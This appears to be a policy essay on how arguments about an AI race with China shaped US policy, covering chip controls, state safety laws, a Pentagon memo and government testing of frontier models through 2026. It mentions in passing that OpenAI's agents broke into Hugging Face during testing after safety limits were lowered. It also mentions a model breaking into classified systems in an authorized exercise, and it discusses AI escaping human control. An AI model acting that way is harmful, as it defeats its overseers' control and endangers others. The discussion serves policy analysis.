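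This evidence doesn't show what caused these beliefs. Americans may believe in a race because politicians and executives have told them about one for years, or because they follow the news from China. Polls can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can the 2018 experiment, because it told every participant that a race was beginning. The experiment did show that adding an appeal to stay ahead had no clear effect on people who had already been told about the race. That is some evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that every mention of China makes the public more hawkish.

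The evidence is thinner for people who are already hawkish. Zhang and Dafoe's sample included 470 Republicans, or fewer than 120 for each message, too few to detect an effect of the size found in the whole sample. In Gallup's survey, Republicans supported AI weapons more than Democrats did. A speaker who tells such an audience that China already has autonomous weapons is describing the situation in which most Americans wanted to build them. It would be safer to explain what could go wrong with the weapons, or to describe an agreement that would stop both countries from building them.

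## The race with China as an argument in Washington

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want safety rules. In Washington, officials and lobbyists have often argued that the country has to choose between them, because China will pull ahead if American companies slow down. Since 2017 they have used the race to argue for military spending, against safety laws, and both for and against limits on chip sales to China.

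### From China's plan to chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that called the new contest at least as important as the space race. The table gives examples from the same history.

| Year | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
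|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | Opponents of a California safety bill | No mandatory safety tests |
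| 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | More data centers, and looser copyright rules for training data |

Altman told the officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most mental work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

The National Security Commission on AI had more influence. Congress created it to advise the government, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In October 2022, the year after the commission's report, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department publicly justified the restrictions by citing the chips' military uses.

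A further reason for some people in and around the administration was their belief that AGI might arrive soon and then improve quickly, giving the first country to build it a lasting advantage. If that is right, even a short delay to China's progress could decide the outcome, and chips are one of the few ingredients of AI that the United States can withhold.

Several supporters of this policy were worried about AI catastrophe. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces much of the work on the controls to people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the White House science office. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund CSET and paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. (The foundation, now called Coefficient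 Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so the site had a reason to play this down.)

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and often warns about catastrophe, has also called for tighter controls on chip exports. In a 2024 essay he described a strategy in which allied democracies would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share in the benefits, or face the allies' stronger military.

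This doesn't show that fear of catastrophe produced the controls. An official who once studied human extinction can restrict chips out of concern about the Chinese navy, and ordinary hawks wanted the same policy. Companies and defense contractors were already using the race argument, but people who feared catastrophe raised its stakes by suggesting that second place could be permanent. Someone who believes that may tolerate a lot of danger at home to stay ahead, including danger those people had hoped to prevent.

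### The case against state safety laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of powerful AI models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument persuaded him.

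In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but Congress did not enact it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote advertisements for the moratorium that said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

Companies made similar arguments to the White House that year. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its policy submission and cited it in support of every proposal. Google and OpenAI objected to having many different state laws, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI but also to improve its ability to assess powerful systems. A company can therefore cite the race while asking for more oversight, although this was less common.

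### One race, two strategies

The Biden and Trump administrations agreed that the United States was in a race with China but disagreed about how to win it. Biden's officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, so they restricted chip exports to China and later introduced a rule that limited other countries' access to American technology as well. At home, Biden ordered AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. His officials evidently thought the country could compete with China while regulating AI companies to some extent.

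Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. Some of his advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". If AGI is not near, keeping chips from China matters less relative to market share. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined victory as the world running on American technology. He argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own.

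The White House then published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which is about winning "a race to achieve global dominance". Its three signatories, including Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, compared this to winning the space race. They told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it money for AI projects. They also proposed exporting American hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (Axios, 2025).

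The plan was more mixed than critics sometimes suggest, since it also included research on controlling AI systems, evaluations of the most advanced models for national-security risks, and stronger enforcement of the chip controls. The administration later loosened some of those controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

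An advocate who persuades an official that there is a race with China has little control over what the official does next. The official's response depends on what they think the prize is and when someone might win it.

### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, applied the race argument to its own weapons and offices in January 2026. In a strategy memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

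The memorandum turned this judgment into instructions:

- AI suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, including in testing and certification, and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't set by law.
- New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

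Hegseth didn't say what he meant by "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson read it as a mismatch between what humans want and what AI systems do, which is how AI researchers use the word. The phrase appears in a passage about faster adoption, so it could also mean imperfect agreement among the department's offices. The first reading is more alarming, but a department that puts new models into service within a month and treats testing as a possible obstacle would be taking risks under either reading.

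The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk. It never names China, and it describes the United States as already ahead of its adversaries in military AI. That description weakens Hegseth's case, because a country with a lead has more time for testing than one that is behind. He could reply that the lead would disappear if the department slowed down, but he would then need to say how quickly.

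Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumed a race exists without arguing for it. Orders normally omit such arguments, but the omission gives an officer who thinks a system needs another month of tests no reasoning to dispute. Many of the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, described earlier, would probably sympathize with that officer.

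### How race talk could do harm

Critics have warned about the race argument since it was new. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that talk of a race, as well as a race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Defense specialists soon raised similar concerns. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, presents the "AI arms race" narrative itself as a source of significant new risks.

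One worry is that talk of a race with China is self-fulfilling. American leaders say that China is racing, so they spend more and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders see the spending and the restrictions, conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, and speed up. American leaders then point to China's response as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk creates a security dilemma this way.

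In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and that most of their influential advisers doubt it is imminent. The leaders mainly want businesses to adopt AI so that the economy grows.

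Transformer offers some evidence for this. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. But this evidence is public, and a secret program would not appear in a five-year plan. Much of the analysis also comes from one circle of researchers, since Ó hÉigeartaigh has co-written a paper on the subject with the person who wrote Transformer's history.

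A second worry is that American talk of dominance undercuts Chinese advocates of AI safety. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Opponents of guardrails could ask why China should restrain itself when the Americans won't. This is only one person's comment, though, and around the same time China's premier announced a plan for governing AI that called for safe and controllable systems.

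A third worry is that the race makes safety rules look like surrender. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that speed does more for national security than oversight would. He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads are that short, the United States gives up its safety rules for an advantage it will soon lose.

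Abiri's own research complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story is mostly American. President Xi Jinping told China's leaders in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 China dropped a proposal to make companies get a license before releasing generative AI, although it kept security assessments and political censorship. Some scholars think competition with the United States influenced the decision to drop the proposal. Both accounts can be true if Chinese leaders want to beat the United States at chips and industrial AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

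The critics' claim that American talk of a race pushes China to race is also in tension with their claim that China isn't racing. Americans have talked this way since 2017, so if the first claim were right, we would expect China to be racing by now. Perhaps the effect is slow or needs a stronger provocation than speeches, but so far the critics' best evidence about China counts against their claim about the effect of the talk. Rendall and colleagues more cautiously say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

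### Rivalry and the value of a lead

Defenders of the race argument can reply that the two countries are rivals whatever their competition is called. Some critics agree, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who call competition inevitable for now. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says the competition and its risks are real, though he thinks American strategy rests on an incomplete picture. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races that hardly anyone controls, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

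The reply is most convincing about weapons. China's armed forces have written openly for years about "intelligentized" warfare, and they buy AI for drones, intelligence analysis and command. An article in Defense One (2018) argued that no major military was likely to limit itself in a technology this important, and that a future agreement would be hard to verify. Evidence that China isn't trying to build superintelligence does little to reassure an admiral who is worried about drones near Taiwan. Evidence about Chinese drones also doesn't show that California should leave chatbots untested, but a speaker who talks about a "race" can move from one subject to the other without noticing.

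Another argument for staying ahead of China is likely to appeal to people who care about safety. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would leave "room to maneuver". With a two-year lead, he argued, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first, which it couldn't do with a lead of only a month. The longer lead would also let it negotiate safety rules for everyone.

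The argument for racing China depends on the United States keeping its lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because knowledge about AI spreads so easily. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and China's DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the answers of American ones. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, where success depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. This is a reason to use chip controls to keep a lead, and not to expect much from weaker safety rules.

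The leader must also choose to use the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. The Pentagon's memorandum supports their objection, since Hegseth claimed a lead and used the race as a reason to accept more risk. Another government might act differently, but an advocate who helps build the lead can't choose who will be in office when the time comes to use it.

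### Did the argument change policy?

Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Many policies that people defended by pointing to China did go through, but the argument may have come after the decision to adopt them.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, its answer to OpenAI's o1. David Sacks said that R1 proved the president right. But R1 can't have been the reason for the revocation, because Republicans had promised it in their platform six months earlier, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A general wish to stay ahead of China may have contributed to that promise, but so did Republicans' dislike of regulation, which extends to many industries.

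Commercial interest is just as hard to separate from the race argument. Companies that opposed SB 1047 wanted to avoid costs and legal liability, and would have wanted this even if China had no AI industry. The most useful cases are those in which companies' interests and the race argument conflicted. The 2022 chip controls cut American companies off from valuable customers, and the government imposed them anyway. This suggests that security concerns had some influence on the decision independent of commercial interest. It doesn't show that talk of a race had that influence, because the Chinese military's use of chips would have worried officials without it.

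The moratorium on state laws failed even though the race argument and the industry's interests both supported it. When the administration loosened chip controls, companies on opposing sides, such as Anthropic and Nvidia, each claimed that their preferred policy would help America win. The race argument couldn't settle that dispute, so something else must have decided the policy.

Early drafts, emails and interviews would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials changed their position after hearing about China or added China to a position they already held. Researchers could also compare similar bills in states where opponents did and didn't mention China, although opponents probably raise China when they expect a close vote, which would bias the comparison. A cleaner test would be to send legislative staff the same summary of a safety bill, add a paragraph about China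 to half of the copies, and ask what the staff would recommend. Using a bill that no company had lobbied on would rule out commercial pressure as an explanation for any difference in their answers.

### Security arguments against racing

A hawk who dismisses appeals to global cooperation may still listen to the claim that racing makes the United States less safe. The simplest version of this claim applies Jervis's security dilemma to AI. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is an especially hard case, because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Each side may overestimate the other. In a crisis, both might also think they could win, especially if one side doesn't know that the other has already hacked its systems.

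Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if one country seeks lasting dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because it could succeed and leave them helpless, or its builders could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling the system's training to bombing a data center. If every government expects this, none has much reason to attempt a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues call this state of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say that it already exists.

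Two of these three writers had helped spread the race argument. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement less than two months earlier that "America Must Win the AI War". The three writers still include competition in their strategy, such as building drones and making more chips at home. They oppose only attempts to monopolize power, which may be why their strategy could appeal to defense officials who would ignore a call to stop.

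The argument by Hendrycks and colleagues also casts doubt on the language of the Action Plan, where Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national-security necessity. If they are right, a government that announces this goal gives its rivals a reason to prepare sabotage.

Researchers dispute whether their deterrent would work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that it could slow both sides down but warn that it could also lead to war. If companies protect their data centers well enough against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat is a missile, and a government might not believe that a rival would fire one. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless. The theory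 is also a risky argument for restraint, because a listener could accept all of it and conclude that the Pentagon should prepare to attack Chinese data centers.

People who favor racing China to superintelligence assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Another argument against racing is that, if they are right, China's government has every reason to strike before the United States finishes, and the danger of war grows with the size of the expected advantage. Even the winner might lose control of a system built in a hurry, or find that its own leaders had become too powerful to remove.

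This argument is persuasive only to people who share its assumptions. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it. Such leaders may also dismiss the argument. It has little relevance to officials such as Krishnan and David Sacks, who want American chips and software to dominate world markets, since China is unlikely to go to war over market share. Arbel and Tokson make an argument better suited to these officials, that the United States could lead by selling the most reliable and safest AI.

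Rendall and colleagues warn that China could win a race, that the race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of what they build. The first risk is the weakest argument for restraint, because a hawk will answer that China is more likely to win if the United States doesn't try. The argument is stronger with evidence that China isn't racing yet and might not start unless provoked. But that evidence could become outdated, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

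The second worry is that an AI system might find hidden submarines and missile launchers, so that a country could no longer count on its nuclear weapons surviving a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, a country would gain less by winning the race, and would have less reason to race or start a war. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a government could panic over a threat that isn't real.

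They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played governments. The U.S. team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The announcement showed players a risk of chip controls that they might not have considered, though it reflects the moderator's judgment and is not evidence about what China would do.

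The third risk, losing control of AI, is the least like those of earlier arms races. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Officials don't have to trust China to reject that gamble, because an AI system that escapes its American builders endangers Americans. But they do have to believe that such an escape is possible and that slower work would make it less likely.

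An international limit on superintelligence would need inspections that both the United States and China might reject, and better software could eventually let people build such systems on ordinary computers. Rendall and colleagues therefore favor joint research on safety, which could succeed even if other agreements failed. Whoever built superintelligence first would then have a better chance of controlling it. A hawk could object that methods for making AI reliable would also help China build better weapons, so the two governments would have to choose their research topics carefully.

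Talk of a race makes cooperation with China on AI harder to defend but hasn't ruled it out. In 2026 conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists at an event about cooperation on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, and that Bessent would lead the American side.

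## Government testing of AI models on security grounds

In 2025 Britain and the United States each dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government institute that tests advanced AI. A year later the Trump administration, which had begun by removing rules on AI companies, arranged to examine their most capable models before release. It justified this almost entirely on national security grounds. Of the cases here, this comes closest to showing that a security argument can persuade officials who dislike regulation, although those officials had also just seen what one model could do.

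### Two institutes change their names

British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mainly described what the institute already did.

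Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department would deal with bias. He kept loss of control in the institute's remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes a critic from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. His concern about dropping bias is reasonable, because the government institute has better access to the leading models than the programs that took over that work.

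The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." But the center would still test models for national security risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," look for back doors in rivals' AI, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

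Lutnick's statement mentions neither bias nor loss of control. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, and many officials in 2025 would have counted AI escaping human control among them. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao was right about the priorities, but the testing continued.

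### How officials reacted to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their software. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports.

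Government testers had reason to take Mythos seriously. The Al Habtoor Research Centre quotes Senator Mark Warner telling a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's account was secondhand, and the break-ins were part of an authorized exercise, but such a result is still hard for a defense official to dismiss as science fiction.

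Bessent became the administration's main advocate of action. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who rarely dealt with AI policy, was receptive to his concerns about the financial system. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 120 companies instead of 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

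On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that companies may provide versions with weakened safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do if someone got around them. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in August 2024 under President Biden. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

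### What the order requires

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on testing on May 21, but called off the ceremony about three hours before it began. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump then told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

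Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the main change from a leaked draft was to shorten the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to strengthen the defenses of government networks within 30 days and write a classified test of AI models' hacking ability within 60. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

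The order requires nothing of AI companies. They can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that its section on testing does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for new models.

Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Mythos. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful". In January the Pentagon had told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Michael may have seen no contradiction, since he was asking the companies, not the Pentagon, to be careful.

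The table shows how much each step in 2026 obliged companies to do.

| Date | Step | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | CAISI signs testing agreements with three more companies | No |
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order | No |
| Mid-June | Government restricts Anthropic's newest models | Yes |
| Late June | Government asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Formally a request |
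| August 3 | White House says the testing framework is complete | No |
| September | Six companies sign a joint commitment on safety | No |

### What voters said

Republican voters appeared to support testing even before Trump signed the order. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the results of a Morning Consult survey of 750 of them from May 8 to 10. Its sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), campaigns for safeguards on AI. The poll said that Trump was "considering a plan" to let the government test advanced AI "for national security risks" before public release. The published figures show 47% strongly in favor and 30% somewhat in favor, for a total of 77%. (The underlying counts give 76%.)

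The wording probably increased support. Trump's name strongly influences Republicans, and the question offered no argument against testing. The previous question asked whether foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals might use AI to harm Americans, so respondents had already been thinking about enemies. About 77% also supported Trump forcing China to accept American rules on AI in another question, so some respondents may simply have been supporting Trump.

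The AI Policy Institute, also an advocacy group, used more balanced wording in its June 10 and 11 survey of 1,007 likely voters (full questions in *AI Toplines*, 2026). In one question, it described government tests for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, then told respondents that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower American development. Support was 59% overall and 65% among Republicans. We can't tell how much of the difference between the two polls' Republican results comes from Trump's name, the opposing arguments or the different samples.

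The same survey allows a rough comparison between security wording and more general safety wording. The party figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests for national-security risks | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |

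Republicans supported the general safety review as much as the national-security tests, while Democrats supported it more. This is evidence against the idea that conservatives will accept testing only if it is presented as a defense measure. But the survey didn't randomly assign the wordings, and the proposals also differed in who would do the testing. The most popular one left the tests to companies, so distrust of the government may explain part of its lead.

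Most Republicans in both polls preferred mandatory testing or review to the voluntary approach Trump chose. In the Morning Consult poll, 71% of Republicans wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, and 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies. In the later survey, 62% chose required government review and 24% chose voluntary review. Frazier and Rozenshtein also report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory. The voluntary approach therefore doesn't seem to have been a concession to Republican voters.

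### The argument or the demonstration

The timing suggests that Mythos did more to persuade officials than arguments that AI is a security risk. People had been making those arguments for years, and CAISI's remit had included hacking and biological weapons since June 2025. But the administration showed little urgency about testing until April 2026, when Mythos appeared and could break into important systems. CSIS traces the order directly to Mythos.

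Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. One of its sources said officials were already working on this plan before Mythos, so Mythos can't be the whole explanation. Some people in the administration had apparently accepted the case for testing without a dramatic demonstration.

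Seeing Mythos as a security threat probably influenced how officials responded more than whether they responded. Officials who worried about hackers gave the NSA the job of testing models' hacking ability and told agencies to fix their own networks. They might have talked more about legal liability if they had seen Mythos mainly as a company endangering the public, or funded more published research if they had seen it mainly as a scientific finding.

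A comparable shock without an obvious enemy would help to separate the two influences. In early June, Anthropic warned that its models were close to improving themselves without human involvement and called for a temporary global pause, but no pause followed. This is weak evidence about the frame's influence, because Anthropic was making a prediction this time and a pause would cost companies far more than a month of testing.

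Biodefense is a better comparison. Spending there jumped only after the anthrax letters, whereas officials acted on Mythos before any known attack because they could watch the model find flaws in real software. An advocate who wants officials to prepare for a danger may therefore do better to arrange a test on the officials' own systems than to describe the danger in more frightening terms.

Security arguments also worked against the order. Bessent wanted to protect banks and the government from hackers, while Sacks wanted to protect the American lead over China. Trump listened to both men, and the resulting order let the government examine models but not block them. Security arguments can get the president to consider testing, but opponents can reply that testing helps a rival.

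### A hawkish case for oversight

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran and China, studies how America's adversaries use AI. Her August article *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), which appeared in The National Interest, called for stronger federal oversight of AI companies. Its main example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

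Siskind barely mentions foreign enemies in the published excerpt of her argument. She objects that AI companies talk about dangerous models as if they were "forces of nature". She writes that someone at OpenAI lowered the model's safety limits for the test, and someone gave the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. She finds it alarming that the company took so little responsibility. She also criticizes company leaders who warn of human extinction while continuing to build more powerful systems.

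Much of this is an ethics frame by the definitions used here, because it's about what a company owes the people its product could harm. It also appeals to a value that conservatives often endorse, that people should answer for their own decisions. Michael's comment about "responsibility" was similar, though much shorter. Both examples show that hawks will use moral arguments themselves when the culprit is a large technology company, but not that such arguments persuade hawks, since we don't know what first convinced Siskind or Michael.

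### What the tests leave out

The executive order defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI could still test it for biological risks under its separate agreements, if the company cooperated.

The definition also leaves out most of what people mean by loss of control. Hacking ability is part of that danger, because an AI system that can break into computers has more ways to escape. But testing what a model can do on request doesn't show how it will behave on its own. The timing is also a problem. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a company could have a dangerous accident long before the government's 30 days began.

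Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are another gap. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), the fullest account of the White House's August 4 meeting with companies, reports that officials said they would not extend the voluntary tests to these models for now. This is odd from a security standpoint, since a company can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* suggests that officials may be reconsidering.

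The order does not cover bias, surveillance or lost jobs. This omission was predictable, because an official who justifies testing as a defense against hackers has no reason to add a test for unfair loan decisions. In Britain, Kyle at least said which programs would take over the work on bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) says that the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory draws it toward military uses of AI, which carry their own security risks.

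### Secrecy

The security concerns used to justify testing AI models have also been used to justify keeping the results secret. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the instruction came amid growing concern about misuse of models such as Mythos. In August officials decided that only participating companies would see the new testing framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had still not published it by September 10.

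Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of test questions would let companies train their models to pass, and a published list of flaws would help attackers. But nobody outside the process can judge whether the government's tests are any good or what passing them means. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of heavy regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

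Secrecy can also weaken the security argument. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish again, noting that the center had publicly exposed security flaws in leading Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). American businesses choosing between American and Chinese models can't use such findings if they are kept secret.

### Power without rules

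The government took its toughest action of 2026 without relying on the executive order. In mid-June, it restricted foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, days after its release. One account describes this as an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called it the first known case in which the government had told a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public.

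Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026). OpenAI complied. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, calls the arrangement a "soft" compliance system, because a company can hardly refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

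People who want dangerous models stopped may welcome these actions, but a president who can block a model without clear rules can also approve one without them. He could use this power to favor or punish particular companies, and the public would struggle to tell this from a real security decision. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and its reasons for restricting Anthropic's models. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that only Congress can provide stable rules, because one telephone call can stop an order. The Pentagon's climate programs were unstable for the same reason.

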